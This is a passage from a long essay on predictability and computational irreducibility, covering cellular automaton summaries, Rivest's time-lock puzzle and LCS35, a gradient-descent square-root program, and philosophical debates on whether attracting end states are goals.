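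Their other summaries of Rule 110 keep much more information. With blocks of six, they reduced the 64 possible block states to 63 colours, and with blocks of twelve they could remove 1,131 of the 4,096 states. These summaries drop only irrelevant information, so the new automata are still as hard to predict in the long run as Rule 110. After enough steps, a program can also ignore every block that can no longer occur. With blocks of 21 cells, this cuts the table of block updates to about 3% of its full size, but at any given block size the saving is again a constant factor.

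Rule 30 cannot have a summary like the one that takes Rule 110 to Rule 0. In Rule 30, changing a cell's left neighbour always changes the cell's new colour, a fact that Jen's proof about the rule's columns relied on. We can therefore construct a previous row for any row by choosing its cells one at a time, working leftwards. Every pattern can occur at every step, so there is no impossible block on which to base such a summary. The same argument works for Rules 45, 106 and 154, each of which has an outer neighbour with this property.

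Israeli and Goldenfeld expected nearly all automata to have summaries at a large enough scale. In their samples of 10,000 random rules, the share with at least one impossible block approached 100% as the blocks grew. But an impossible block gives only the kind of summary that takes Rule 110 to Rule 0, so they also tested randomly generated rules, allowing only maps that gave each colour to half of the states. Summaries became more common as the rule tables became simpler, and the table for a large block is always simple in the sense that a short program can generate it. This suggests their expectation may be right, but the test used artificial rules in place of real blocks, and they could not prove the connection.

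Some universal automata have informative summaries. Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik built a universal automaton with 14 colours and left part of its rule table blank. Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the blanks with an instruction to leave the cell unchanged, and found a four-colour summary in which nothing ever changes. It records only where three kinds of permanent structure are. They had some choice in completing the rule, so this example is not evidence about universal automata in general.

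### Ghomi's graded predictions

In *Setting the Demons Loose* (2022), the philosopher Hamed Tabatabaei Ghomi uses the summary that takes Rule 110 to Rule 0 in a more general argument. He argues that irreducibility rules out prediction only at the maximum standard, meaning prediction for all cases, over unlimited time, or with perfect accuracy, precision and certainty. No scientific prediction meets that standard, even the best ones in astronomy, yet we still call the systems they describe predictable. He concludes that a system can be irreducible and still be predictable in every sense that matters in practice.

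He reaches this by considering three possible meanings of irreducibility. If it means that no algorithm can tell, for every input, whether a universal machine will halt, different algorithms could still give the right answer for large groups of inputs. If it means that no method has a better growth rate than simulation, a method with a worse growth rate could still be faster for small n. For example, a method that takes 2^n − 1 operations is faster than one that takes 100n for every n up to 9. If it means that finding the exact answer belongs to a class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient method, approximate answers often take little computation to find.

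Ghomi's weaker standards come in degrees. Forecasts can vary in how many cases they cover, how far ahead they look, and how accurate, precise and certain they are. His main illustration is the Brier score, which meteorologists use to grade probability forecasts. For each occasion, it adds up the squared differences between the probabilities given and what happened (1 for the outcome that occurred, 0 for the others), and then it averages over the occasions. Scores range from 0 for a forecaster who is always certain and right to 2 for one who is always certain and wrong. Someone who picks the right one of two outcomes 60% of the time scores 0.48 if she claims 60% confidence and 0.66 if she claims 90%. Ghomi gives no score at which a system counts as predictable, and he doubts that anyone could set one without being arbitrary.

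Ghomi's logical point seems right. A theorem that ruled out every shortcut to the exact state would not rule out a shortcut to a less detailed description. But it would not show that such a shortcut exists, and a question with a smaller answer is not always easier. The colour of one cell is a single bit, yet finding it for an arbitrary starting row of Rule 110 is a P-complete problem, so a dramatic shortcut is unlikely. Ghomi goes too far when he writes that irreducibility disappears in a coarse-grained view however we define it. Rule 110 with 63 colours is a coarse-grained view, and it is no easier to predict than the original in the long run.

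His standards also measure how good an answer is, but not whether the question was worth answering. The forecast that a given block of Rule 110 will not be 01010 gets a perfect Brier score at every step after the start. It is certain for every starting row, but nobody learns anything from it because the answer never varies. For cells of Rule 30's centre column that nobody has computed, giving black and white 50% each scores about 0.5, and nobody knows a method that takes little computation and does noticeably better. Neither forecast is useful, even though the first has a perfect score.

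The extreme case is a summary that gives every state the same colour. Israeli and Goldenfeld excluded it because it always passes their test. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) raises the same difficulty for attempts to define emergence by requiring summaries to be consistent with the details. A useful summary must therefore pass the test and also give answers that vary with the starting row in ways somebody cares about.

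Rule 184 meets both conditions. It is a simple model of one-lane traffic in which each black cell is a car that moves one place to the right whenever the space ahead is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld summarized blocks of two cells by the number of cars in them, which gives three colours, for empty road, free-flowing traffic and jams. These summaries follow an exact rule and show where the jams are without tracking every car, but they are less useful for learning about a particular car.

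Israeli and Goldenfeld required exact agreement, but statistical physicists often accept a summary that follows its rule only approximately or with some randomness. The review *Cellular Automata* (2026) describes how they replace the cells of a traffic-like automaton with a smooth density that follows an equation for flow. Ghomi's grades of accuracy and certainty suit these predictions well, since the forecaster can say how large the error is likely to be.

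Ghomi was writing against philosophers such as Mark Bedau, who used irreducibility to explain emergence, the appearance of features in a whole system that we can derive from its parts only by simulation. Zwirn defends a view close to Bedau's. He points out that beings who could run thousands of steps in their heads would be less surprised by an automaton than we are, but would still have to go through the steps. Zwirn's and Ghomi's views on prediction are compatible, because Zwirn is describing the computation needed to find the exact state, and Ghomi denies only that needing that computation makes everything about the system unpredictable.

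### Pockets of reducibility and what networks learned

In the essay *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024), Wolfram says that every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", aspects that someone can work out with limited effort. He thinks science succeeds because scientists mostly study these pockets. The claim that there are infinitely many can be easy to satisfy. In rule 110, for example, Israeli and Goldenfeld found new impossible patterns at every block size they examined, and each pattern is a small pocket. Wolfram says it is unclear in advance how much the pockets will matter for the things we care about.

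Wolfram's practical question is whether machine learning can find useful pockets. He trained a neural network with 59 layers and about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of one automaton, whose pictures mix simple and complicated regions. The network received the top half of each picture, in rows 64 cells wide, and had to predict the bottom half. It usually got the simple regions right. In complicated regions it was often roughly right but wrong in the details, and the errors grew further down the picture. Longer training helped, though he thought the improvement was levelling off.

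Wolfram attributes this failure to irreducibility. He may be right, but the failure of one fairly small network is weak evidence that no shortcut exists, and he also stresses that a network's design limits which regularities it can learn. Even where the network succeeded, it didn't provide a shortcut. Simulating 64 steps of a row of 64 cells takes 4,096 cell updates, whereas the network needs at least one arithmetic operation for most of its 800,000 parameters. The experiment shows that a network can learn some regularities from examples without being given the rule, but not that using them takes less computation than applying the rule.

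A network can also learn the rule itself, which makes prediction accurate but saves no steps. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a network that learned to predict the next row of Rule 110 from random rows of 32 cells, and then ran on longer rows. Someone who wants row 1,000 still has to apply the network 1,000 times.

In another experiment, Wolfram tested whether networks could compress pictures of automata. He used autoencoders, which reduce a picture to a few numbers and then try to rebuild it. One trained on billions of ordinary images compressed some automaton pictures well but had trouble with the complicated ones. He then trained a small one on 10 million pictures from a single rule, allowing it only two numbers per picture, and the results were at best very approximate. Two numbers is a severe limit, though, and the rule and starting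 row already give a short description of any such picture. The network would have had to learn the computation that turns that description back into the picture. Networks did better at sorting, and one that arranged pictures from many rules by similarity came close to recovering Wolfram's four classes.

The forecaster did not need to attribute a goal to the automaton in any of these cases. Rule 146 breaks up large black regions from almost any starting row, and someone could call that its goal, but we know about this behavior only because we worked it out from the rule table. The supposed goal also leaves out the exact rate, one cell from each end per step, which the summary includes. The traffic summary likewise does not assume that the cars want to get anywhere. These automata do not settle whether attributing goals is the only shortcut for predicting a capable optimizer, because none of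 them contains an optimizer in any useful sense. They do show that low-resolution prediction can have other sources, so being able to predict a system's result with little computation is not by itself evidence that a goal made the prediction possible.

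## A puzzle built to force step-by-step calculation

Nobody has proved that Rule 30 lacks a shortcut, and it wasn't designed to prevent one. In *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996) set out to design a calculation that outsiders could finish only by doing every step. They wanted to encrypt a message so that nobody could read it until a chosen amount of time had passed. For example, a bidder could seal a bid until the auction closed, or a diarist could lock a diary for fifty years.

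One simple approach is to encrypt the message with a key short enough for a computer to find by trying every possibility. Rivest and colleagues rejected it because a thousand computers could split the search and finish a thousand times faster, and because a lucky solver might find the key early. They wanted a puzzle with a fixed number of steps that must be done one after another.

Their puzzle uses arithmetic modulo n, which keeps only the remainder after division by n. The puzzle-maker multiplies two large secret primes, p and q, to get n, chooses a number t, and publishes n and t. The solver starts with 2 and squares t times, reducing the result modulo n each time. Each squaring doubles the exponent, so the results are 2^2, 2^4, 2^8, ..., 2^(2^t), all modulo n. The puzzle-maker adds the last result to the message's key and publishes the sum, so anyone who finds that result can subtract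 it to get the key and read the message. To make the puzzle last T seconds on a computer that does S squarings a second, the puzzle-maker sets t = T × S.

The puzzle is a fully specified system. Its state is a single number that starts at 2, and its rule is to square that number modulo n. With n = 77 and t = 10, the solver gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the answer is 16.

### Why more computers do not help

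If two people split those ten squarings, the second would have to start from the fifth result, 4, which nobody knows until the first person has finished. For the same reason, extra computers help only by dividing up a little of the work inside each squaring. Rivest and colleagues compared the puzzle to pregnancy, since two women cannot have a baby in four and a half months.

Simulating Rule 30 to row n takes about n² cell updates, but the cells within a row do not depend on each other, so a computer with 2n + 1 processors could update a whole row at once and reach row n in n rounds. Wolfram counts total work, as do Zwirn and Delahaye, but total work does not determine how long a person must wait for an answer. Cryptographers count time separately. *A Survey of Two Verifiable Delay Functions* (Boneh, Bünz and Fisch, 2024) defines a function as sequential if no algorithm can compute it in less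 than time T, even if the number of processors grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

Checking an answer is easier to divide among people than computing it. If somebody claims that the fifth result is 4 and the tenth is 16, one person can check the first five squarings while another checks the last five. Practical methods save far more time. Freitag and Komargodski, in *The Cost of Statistical Security in Interactive Proofs for Repeated Squaring*, describe a method by Wesolowski in which the solver sends a single extra number and the work of checking does not grow with t, although its security depends on a stronger assumption. Anyone who trusts that assumption can confirm the state after trillions of steps without repeating them, but only once somebody else has done the computation.

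### The shortcut for someone who knows the factors

The puzzle-maker can skip the squarings. By Euler's theorem, if a number has no factor in common with n, raising it to the power φ(n) = (p − 1)(q − 1) gives 1 modulo n. Since 77 = 7 × 11, φ(77) is 6 × 10 = 60, so 2^60 is 1 modulo 77. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2^10 = 1024, which is 17 × 60 + 4. The seventeen sixties contribute only a factor of 1, so the answer is 2^4 = 16.

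The saving grows with t. After a million squarings the exponent is 2^1,000,000, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 60, and 2^16 is 9 modulo 77. The puzzle-maker finds the remainder of a huge power like 2^1,000,000 with the square-and-multiply method, which writes the exponent in binary, squares once for each digit after the first, and multiplies by the base whenever that digit is 1. A million has 20 binary digits, so this takes 19 squarings. According to *On the History of the Square and Multiply Algorithm* (2026), the same method does the core arithmetic of RSA, the widely used encryption system that Rivest and Shamir co-invented.

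Repeated squaring was the shortcut for the powers of 3 in base 6. It is slow for the solver here only because the exponent 2^t has t + 1 binary digits.

For any n, the formula 2^(2^t mod φ(n)) mod n is a closed form for the state at step t. The small puzzle also has a shortcut that does not require the factors. Its results repeat every four steps, so a solver can find the cycle by writing out the first five. With large primes chosen at random, the cycle is almost certain to be far too long for a solver to complete.

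### An assumption that nobody has proved

The puzzle relies on two unproved assumptions, that factoring a large n is hard and that a solver who cannot factor n has to do the squarings. Finding φ(n) is as hard as factoring n, because the factors are easy to compute from n and φ(n). In the small example, n − φ(n) + 1 = 77 − 60 + 1 = 18 is the sum of the two primes, and only 7 and 11 add up to 18 and multiply to 77. On the second assumption, Rivest and colleagues wrote only that repeated squaring "seems" to be intrinsically sequential and that they knew of no obvious way to do much of it in parallel. *Optimization Modulo Integer Linear-Exponential Programs* (2025) still describes it as a conjecture.

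The best evidence that the puzzle requires t sequential steps is a proof that certain kinds of shortcut would also factor n. In *On the Security of Time-Lock Puzzles and Timed Commitments*, Katz, Loss and Xu considered methods that start from the given number and only multiply or invert earlier results, with unlimited parallel computing. Each round of multiplication can at most double the largest exponent reached so far, so a method that uses fewer than t rounds cannot reach 2^t directly. If it still gets the right answer, it must have found a smaller exponent that gives the same result, and the two exponents can be used to factor n.

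For example, suppose n = 77 and a solver discovers that 2^4 gives the right answer. Then 2^1024 and 2^4 are equal modulo 77, so 2^1020 is 1 modulo 77. Halving the exponent twice gives 2^255, which is 43 modulo 77, and 43² is 1 modulo 77. So 43² − 1, which is 42 × 44, is a multiple of 77, although neither 42 nor 44 is. Each must therefore contain one of the prime factors of 77, and 42 is 6 × 7 while 44 is 4 × 11.

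Freitag and Komargodski think results like this one explain why nobody had made progress on the conjecture in almost three decades, since a general speedup would be a new way to factor. But the theorem covers only methods that can show how they built their answer by multiplication, so someone might find the answer another way, perhaps by exploiting the digits of the numbers. Rotem and Segev proved a similar result for methods that may also add, but those methods cannot look at the digits either. Katz and colleagues also showed that, unless factoring is easy, there is no such proof for methods that only have to express their final answer as a product of powers of the numbers they were given, without showing each multiplication.

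Factoring n may not stay hard, because Peter Shor's algorithm would factor it in polynomial time on a large enough quantum computer. The slowest part of that algorithm is itself modular exponentiation by repeated squaring.

Asking for less detail does not seem to help the solver either. Cryptographers also use a stronger conjecture, that nobody can tell the true answer from a random square modulo n without doing the squarings. If this is true, there is no useful summary of the kind Israeli and Goldenfeld found for cellular automata, because a method that quickly predicted the last digit better than chance, for example, would separate true answers from random ones. Katz and colleagues could not extend their proof to the stronger conjecture.

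### The 35-year puzzle

In April 1999, MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science celebrated its 35th anniversary by sealing a time capsule. Rivest supplied a puzzle, known as LCS35, whose solution would open the capsule, and he wanted the puzzle to take 35 years to solve. According to The Register (2019), n had 616 digits and t was 79,685,186,856,218.

In a later talk, *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, Rivest explained how he arrived at a number of that size. He had estimated that a 1999 computer could do 3,000 squarings a second, or 94.6 billion in the first year. At that speed the puzzle would have taken more than 800 years. He assumed that computers would get 22% faster each year until 2012 and 7.5% faster each year after that, which reduced the time to about 35 years.

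Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, finished the calculation on 15 April 2019, about 15 years early. According to Rivest's slides, *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (2019), it took him three years and three months. That works out at about 780,000 squarings a second, 260 times the 1999 rate. Under Rivest's assumptions, a computer from 2016, around when Fabrot must have started, would have been only about 17 times as fast as one from 1999. Fabrot used an ordinary Intel processor and a free arithmetic library. A second team, led by Simon Peffers, finished on 10 May after two months, using a new squaring algorithm on a chip that users can rewire for a single task.

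Both teams did every squaring. Rivest told MIT CSAIL, in *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*, that the challenge of doing roughly 80 trillion squarings remained unbroken, but that each one took far fewer resources than he had predicted. His forecast was wrong about the resources needed per step, which depend on engineering, but the solutions did not refute the conjecture about the number of steps. One team was also nearly 20 times as fast as the other, which counts against the 1996 paper's claim that an individual's hardware is within a small constant factor of an intelligence agency's.

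The decoded message included a number from which the solver could work out a prime factor of n and then check the answer with the puzzle-maker's formula. For LCS35, the formula takes a little over 2,000 squarings, which would have taken less than a second even at Rivest's 1999 speed. If Fabrot had known the factor at the start, the formula would have replaced 80 trillion squarings.

Rivest has since issued a successor with t = 2^56, which requires about 900 times as many squarings as LCS35. According to ScienceBlogs' *Ron Rivest publishes new time lock puzzle* (2019), its modulus has 3,072 bits instead of about 2,048. At the Peffers team's speed, the new puzzle would take about 150 years. MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* gives an expected time of at least 15 years, which leaves plenty of room for faster hardware.

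### What the published number already fixes

Rivest and Fabrot both knew the rule, the starting number, n and t. The only other relevant thing Rivest knew was a pair of primes, each about 308 digits long. Every whole number has exactly one set of prime factors, so publishing n also fixed p, q and φ(n), and the primes were not independent facts about the system. The logically omniscient agents in formal models of knowledge would have had the answer as soon as they read the puzzle. Most people can quickly factor 77, but nobody knows how to factor a 616-digit number like n in a reasonable time.

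Someone can therefore know a mechanism exactly without knowing its shortcuts. Rivest didn't have to find the factors because he chose the primes first and multiplied them, which takes almost no computation. With the same two primes, he can quickly calculate the state after any number of squarings from almost any starting number, whereas a table of answers would cover only the cases it listed.

Whether the puzzle is computationally irreducible depends on whether n grows with t. For a fixed n it is reducible, because factoring n takes a fixed amount of work, however large. Once t is large enough, factoring n and then using the formula takes less work than repeated squaring. To keep the conjecture from failing this way, cryptographers let the primes get longer as t increases, so that factoring always takes more work than squaring.

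Rivest and colleagues based the puzzle on a random-number generator that Blum, Blum and Shub had built from repeated squaring modulo n. Someone who doesn't know the factors of n should see no pattern in the generator's output, but someone who does can jump to any position. Like the powers of 3, the generator has irregular output but a very good shortcut. The comparison with Rule 30 is limited, because people deliberately put the primes into n, and there is no particular reason to expect something similar in Rule 30's table of eight colours.

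Attributing a goal to the squarings would not have helped Fabrot, because they do not tend towards any particular kind of result. The small puzzle ends at 16 if it starts from 2, and at 4 if it starts from 3. Knowing that Rivest wanted to seal a message is enough to predict that the decoded text would be readable, but not to calculate the number that decodes it. Rivest's shortcut uses Euler's theorem and two primes, and requires no assumption about the system's purpose.

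## A drive to the airport and a program that finds a square root

A friend driving a passenger to the airport tends towards a particular result, unlike the squarings in Rivest's puzzle. From beliefs about the friend's wishes, planning and knowledge of the city, the passenger can predict that they will arrive, but not which turns the friend will take. The prediction would be the same if the friend lived in another part of the city and had to take completely different turns.

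In the 2008 essay on Read the Sequences that introduced the example, Yudkowsky describes the friend's knowledge as a relation between the friend and the city. The passenger has to believe that this relation holds but doesn't need to know any of the streets. The forecast also depends on the car running and at least one route being open, so a good driver can get round a closed road but not a flooded city.

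The passenger's beliefs come from years of experience with this friend and with drivers in general, and the passenger cannot check them by inspecting the friend's brain. Once the passenger has that experience, each new forecast takes almost no effort. To find out exactly when such forecasts hold, we need a system that steers towards a result and whose mechanism we know completely.

### Finding the square root of 2

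Alex Flint describes such a system in *The ground of optimization* (2020). It is a short program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent, which looks for a function's lowest point by repeatedly moving downhill. The function is (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² = 2 and positive everywhere else. Its slope at x is 4x(x² − 2). The program starts with an estimate, multiplies the slope there by a small number called the step size, subtracts the result from the estimate, and repeats.

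With Flint's step size of 0.001, the program needs about 1,400 steps to gain ten correct digits once its estimate is close. A step size of 0.05 is easier to follow by hand. It makes each new estimate x − 0.2x(x² − 2), which is the old estimate x multiplied by 1.4 − 0.2x².

| Start | Next estimates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2, 1.334, 1.393, 1.410 | settles at 1.414 |
| 3 | −1.2, −1.334, −1.393, −1.410 | settles at −1.414 |
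| 3.4 | −3.101, 1.622, 1.417, 1.415 | settles at 1.414 |
| 4 | −7.2, 64.6, about −53,750 | grows without limit |

The multiplier explains all four results. When x² is between 2 and 12, the multiplier is between 1 and −1, so the estimate moves closer to zero, sometimes changing sign. When x² is below 2, the multiplier is above 1 and the estimate moves away from zero. It cannot overshoot the root from there, because x(1.4 − 0.2x²) increases with x until x is about 1.53, and it equals √2 when x is √2. When x² is above 12, the multiplier is below −1, so every step moves the estimate further from zero.

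The program therefore reaches a square root of 2 from almost any start between −√12 and √12, or about −3.464 and 3.464. The exceptions are isolated points such as 0, where the slope is zero and the estimate never moves, and √7 (about 2.646), from which the estimate lands exactly on 0. Flint's program stops when the slope is nearly zero, so if it started at 0, it would stop at once and give 0 as the square root of 2.

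Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, used a rescaled version of the same function to work out the range of first estimates that don't diverge for every step size. For Flint's step size, this range extends to about 22.4 on either side of zero. Flint's claim that the first estimate can be "any number whatsoever" is too strong, because starting at 23 makes the estimates diverge.

Someone who knows only that the program finds a square root of 2 will predict the right result inside the range and the wrong one outside it, without knowing where the range ends. The multiplier determines where that is. For the friend, the equivalent information would be an exact list of the places from which he could still reach the airport on time.

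Predicting which of the two roots the program will find is harder near the edge of the range. A start of 3.3 ends at −1.414, 3.4 ends at 1.414, 3.45 ends at −1.414, and 3.5 diverges. The bands of starting values that lead to each root get narrower as the start approaches 3.464, so a forecaster who knows the start only roughly can be sure the program will find one of the two roots without knowing which. *Predictability and unpredictability in optical system optimization* (2007) reports a similar effect in lens design, where some fast optimization methods take nearly identical starting designs to different final ones because the sets of starting points leading to each have fractal-like borders.

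A step size that is too large can also make the forecast wrong. Near the root, each step multiplies the program's error by about 1 minus 16 times the step size, a factor of 0.2 in the example. When the step size is above 0.125, this factor is below −1 and the program can no longer settle. *Beyond the Edge of Stability via Two-step Gradient Updates* (2022) proves that for step sizes just above the limit, almost every start between 0 and the root ends in a cycle of two values. With a step size of 0.13, the estimates eventually alternate between about 1.255 and 1.532.

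Hofmann shows that at a step size of exactly 0.25, the rule becomes a formula for tripling an angle. If the first estimate is 2cos θ, the estimate after n steps is 2cos(3ⁿθ), with the sign reversed when n is odd. Despite this closed form, the estimates keep wandering over the whole interval from −2 to 2 for almost every starting point in it. Knowing that the programmer wrote the program to find √2 would not help predict its output.

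### Flint's optimizing systems

Flint uses the program to introduce a general definition of an optimizing system. Such a system tends to evolve towards one of a set of target states from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, even when something disturbs it. The program's target states are those in which the stored estimate is a square root of 2, and its basin is the range of starting states from which it gets there.

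One way to disturb the program is to open it in a debugger and overwrite the estimate while it runs. Flint stresses that few programs survive this. Most would crash or give a wrong answer if a variable were overwritten at random, but this one starts correcting the estimate at the next step. The rule uses only the current estimate, so overwriting it amounts to starting again from a new number. The program recovers if the new number is in the basin and diverges if it is 4. Robustness to this kind of disturbance follows from the basin, so a forecaster who knows the basin learns nothing more from it.

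Systems also differ in how they respond to disturbances to their other parts. Flint compares a ball rolling into a valley with the same ball and valley plus a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. A barrier across the slope stops the ball on its own, but a capable robot will lift the ball over. The robot also makes the system fragile in new ways, since changing one bit in its memory might disable it. In another example, a team is building a house in a closed chamber. If someone removes a wall overnight, the team will put it back the next day.

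The definition excludes some systems that also come to rest, such as Flint's example of billiard balls rolling on a table. The balls eventually stop, but moving one of them while they are rolling changes where they all end up, and they don't return to any small set of arrangements. Flint also excludes a bottle cap that keeps water in its bottle, because the water starts in the target states and would not return to them if somebody took it out. He says the universe, which drifts towards maximum disorder, is at best an extremely weak optimizing system, since nearly all its possible states are already disordered.

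Flint adds a further measure, retargetability: whether a tiny change can give the system a different target. The ball in the valley scores badly because somebody would have to reshape the valley. The program scores well because replacing the 2 in the slope with a 3 changes its target to the square root of 3.

This works only up to a point. With a step size of 0.05, Hofmann's condition for settling holds only when the program is finding the square root of a number below 5. When the target is the square root of 6, about 2.449, the program goes from 1 to 2, 2.8, 1.77 and 2.78, and ends up alternating between about 1.79 and 2.79. A forecaster who had seen it find the square roots of 2, 3 and 4 might well have expected it to find the square root of 6, much as someone might expect a friend who knows one city to find the airport in another.

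### The pinball machine

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that gravity can do what the driver does without being intelligent. A pinball's path off the bumpers is hard to calculate, but everyone knows the ball will end up in the hole at the bottom.

In a simplified version, a ball starts in the top row of a board with ten rows of pegs. At each peg it has a 60% chance of dropping one row and a 40% chance of bouncing back up one, except in the top row, where it always drops. The ball is certain to fall out at the bottom eventually, after an average of about 38 moves. The forecaster needs only the probabilities at each peg and does not have to assume that the ball is trying to get anywhere.

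Even if the ball were equally likely to go up or down at every peg below the top row, it would still be certain to leave the board, after 100 moves on average. Lee and McShea (2020) point out in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* that something moving at random along a line or across a flat surface will also eventually reach any given place, unless boundaries or repelling forces interfere. Reaching a place is therefore poor evidence of being directed towards it, so they measure how much more often than chance something moves towards the goal and how much longer its path is than a direct one. They tried these measures on bacteria swimming towards an attractive chemical and on a person following a heat gradient.

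The same calculation does not work for the passenger. Suppose they give equal probabilities to left, right and straight on at each of ten junctions. If they treated these as independent chances, like the bounces of the ball, any particular route would have a probability of 1 in 59,049. Several routes may lead to the airport, but this still predicts a car that wanders, and the passenger is nearly certain that it will arrive. The one-third probabilities describe the passenger's ignorance of the roads, whereas the 60% and 40% describe the board. The friend's turns are connected to each other by where the airport is, and the separate probabilities leave that out. (An observer's probabilities for each move fail to fix the result of a chess game for much the same reason.)

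Someone who knew what the friend would do at every junction in the city could calculate the arrival without mentioning a goal, as with the pegs. So, as the pinball objection holds, an unpredictable path can have a predictable end without a goal. But this doesn't show that the passenger could predict the arrival without referring to the friend's goal, because the passenger has no equivalent of the probabilities at the pegs.

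Another reader answered the objection by pointing out that water does not flow uphill a little in order to flow downhill a lot later. A driver might well head away from the airport at first to reach a motorway. With a step size of 0.05 the program is like the water, since Hofmann proves that (x² − 2)² never rises from any start in the basin for step sizes up to about 0.1035. But a temporary rise is not enough to show planning. With a step size of 0.12, the program overshoots from an estimate of 1.75 to one of about 0.86, which raises (x² − 2)² from 1.13 to 1.60, and it still converges. The driver differs because he takes the detour for where it leads.

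### Whether an end state that attracts is a goal

Philosophers debated this long before Flint's essay. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* discusses the theory that a system has a goal if it reaches the same state from many starting positions and returns to it after a disturbance. His standard counterexample is a marble in a bowl. It comes to rest at the bottom from any direction and goes back after a nudge, but hardly anyone thinks it has a goal.

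Defenders of the theory tried to exclude the marble with extra conditions. Ernest Nagel proposed that independent variables must govern the system. Bedau replied with a pendulum hanging from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature, which meets the condition but has no more of a goal than an ordinary pendulum. He answered a requirement for two independent restoring forces with a steel pendulum above a magnet. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated excludes that pendulum, but it also excludes a standard case of a goal, the kidneys and muscles that together keep the water in a mammal's blood at about 90%. He argued that adding complexity never helps, even for a pendulum whose rubber band warms and cools with the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge.

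Bedau concluded that the missing ingredient is value, because the behaviour of a system with a goal benefits somebody or something. If a creature used a marble in a bowl as an organ of balance, the marble's movements would serve a goal. He added that the causes of the marble's behaviour would be exactly the same. A forecaster can therefore use the marble's attracting end state to predict where it will stop without settling whether that state is a goal.

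The program that cannot find the square root of 6 shows another problem with equating goals with attracting states. Flint allows a repeating cycle to count as a set of target states, so by his definition this program is an optimizing system whose targets are 1.79 and 2.79. Most people would say that it is trying to find 2.449 and failing. Bedau makes the general point that a defective system would count as directed towards whatever state it keeps returning to. The marble shows that being attracted to an end state is not enough for having a goal, and a system may also have a goal that is not among its attracting states.

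Some writers accept that the marble counts as an optimizer. According to *Defining optimization*, a research group's page on the subject, there is no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system. The group tends to accept this consequence and treat systems with attracting states as optimizers, though its main interest is agents. Tugby (2024) finds it difficult to define goals by what a system would do in other circumstances without running into counterexamples, circularity or triviality. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, treat goals as temporary attractors but also require, among other things, that the system start an action in relation to the goal and end it in a way that registers success or failure. Flint's program has a stopping test, but the test checks for a nearly flat slope, so it would accept 0.

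Knowing the mechanism also seems to weaken the impression of a goal. In the *Intentions* section of *The Society of Mind*, Marvin Minsky describes a block-stacking program called Builder, which seems to want a tower because it rebuilds its tower whenever someone knocks it down. He says that once we know Builder only keeps finding blocks and putting them on top of others, it is not so different from a ball rolling downhill. Nagel, in a passage quoted in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, recalled that physicists before Newton thought falling bodies were directed towards a goal. He left open whether the distinction between goal-directed and other processes always has an objective basis.

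The difference between a marble and a driver matters for prediction when something happens that the forecaster has not analysed. Someone who puts a barrier across the bowl has to work out again where the marble will stop, which will usually be against the barrier. A passenger who hears that a bridge is closed still expects to arrive, perhaps late, without knowing which other bridge the friend will use. Lee and McShea treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree, and the range of obstacles a system can get past seems a reasonable measure of it for a forecaster. By that measure, the square-root program is much closer to the marble than to the driver.

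### What the goal adds to a proof

The argument from the multiplier is already a shortcut. It covers every start between −3.464 and 3.464, whereas simulation tests one start at a time, and it gives the boundary and the speed as well as the result. It does this without assuming that the program wants anything, so for an optimizer this simple, naming a goal is not the only shortcut. For a single start, though, simulating the program takes so few steps that nobody needs a shortcut.

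Predicting from the goal description is much easier, because the forecaster needs no algebra and doesn't even need to know the rule. But they must have some reason to trust the description, such as the programmer's word, a record of tests or somebody else's proof. The description also gives only a property of the result, that its square will be very close to 2. Anyone who wants the digits still has to calculate them, though they can use any method, including one much faster than the program's.

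A goal description can also remain true when the mechanism changes. Suppose the programmer replaces gradient descent with Newton's method, which averages the estimate x with 2/x. Starting from 4, it gives 2.25, 1.569, 1.422 and 1.4142, so it finds the root where gradient descent with a step size of 0.05 diverges. The argument from the multiplier doesn't apply to the new program, which would need another proof. The goal description needs no change, just as the passenger could make the same forecast if a different competent friend were driving. But the description was wrong about the old program starting from 4 and is right about the new one, and the forecaster couldn't have known from the description alone which program to trust.

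## A chess computer built inside the Game of Life

Running the square-root program takes less effort than reasoning about its goal, but the reverse is true of a chess computer that Daniel Dennett imagined in *Real Patterns* (1991). The computer is made entirely of cells in the Game of Life, a cellular automaton. The automaton's rule takes three sentences to state, but working out a single chess move from it would take something like 10^18 cell updates. Someone who treats the same cells as a chess player, which Dennett calls taking the intentional stance, can make a fair guess at the move in their head.

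The automaton is the Game of Life, which the British mathematician John Horton Conway devised in 1970. Its cells form an endless square grid, and each is either on or off. A cell's state at the next step, or tick, depends on how many of its eight neighbours, including the diagonal ones, are on. If exactly three are on, the cell will be on. If exactly two are on, it stays as it is. Otherwise, it will be off.

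If three cells in a row are on and the rest of the grid is off, each end cell has one neighbour on, so it goes off. The middle cell has two and stays on. The cells directly above and below the middle touch all three, so they come on. The row has become a column, and the next tick turns it back into a row. A diagonal line loses its two end cells at every tick, so a line of 1,001 cells is gone after 501 ticks.

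Other small patterns develop in ways that their starting shapes don't reveal. One pattern of five cells takes 1,103 ticks to settle and leaves 116 cells on. Another, with seven cells, takes 5,206. Life is also universal, like Rule 110, so no algorithm can determine for every starting pattern whether it will eventually die out.

The glider is a pattern of five cells that reappears after four ticks, one cell further down and one cell to the right. After four million ticks, it will be a million cells further in each direction if nothing gets in its way. Simulating this would take about 100 million cell updates, even if the program updated only the 25 cells the glider could affect at each tick. Another pattern, the eater, destroys an arriving glider in four ticks and then repairs itself. No cell ever moves, but people who build things in Life think in terms of these objects.

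### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Twenty years earlier, Dennett (1971) had used a chess computer in *Intentional Systems* to compare methods of prediction, which he called stances. He asked what an opponent would have to do to predict the computer's next move from each stance.

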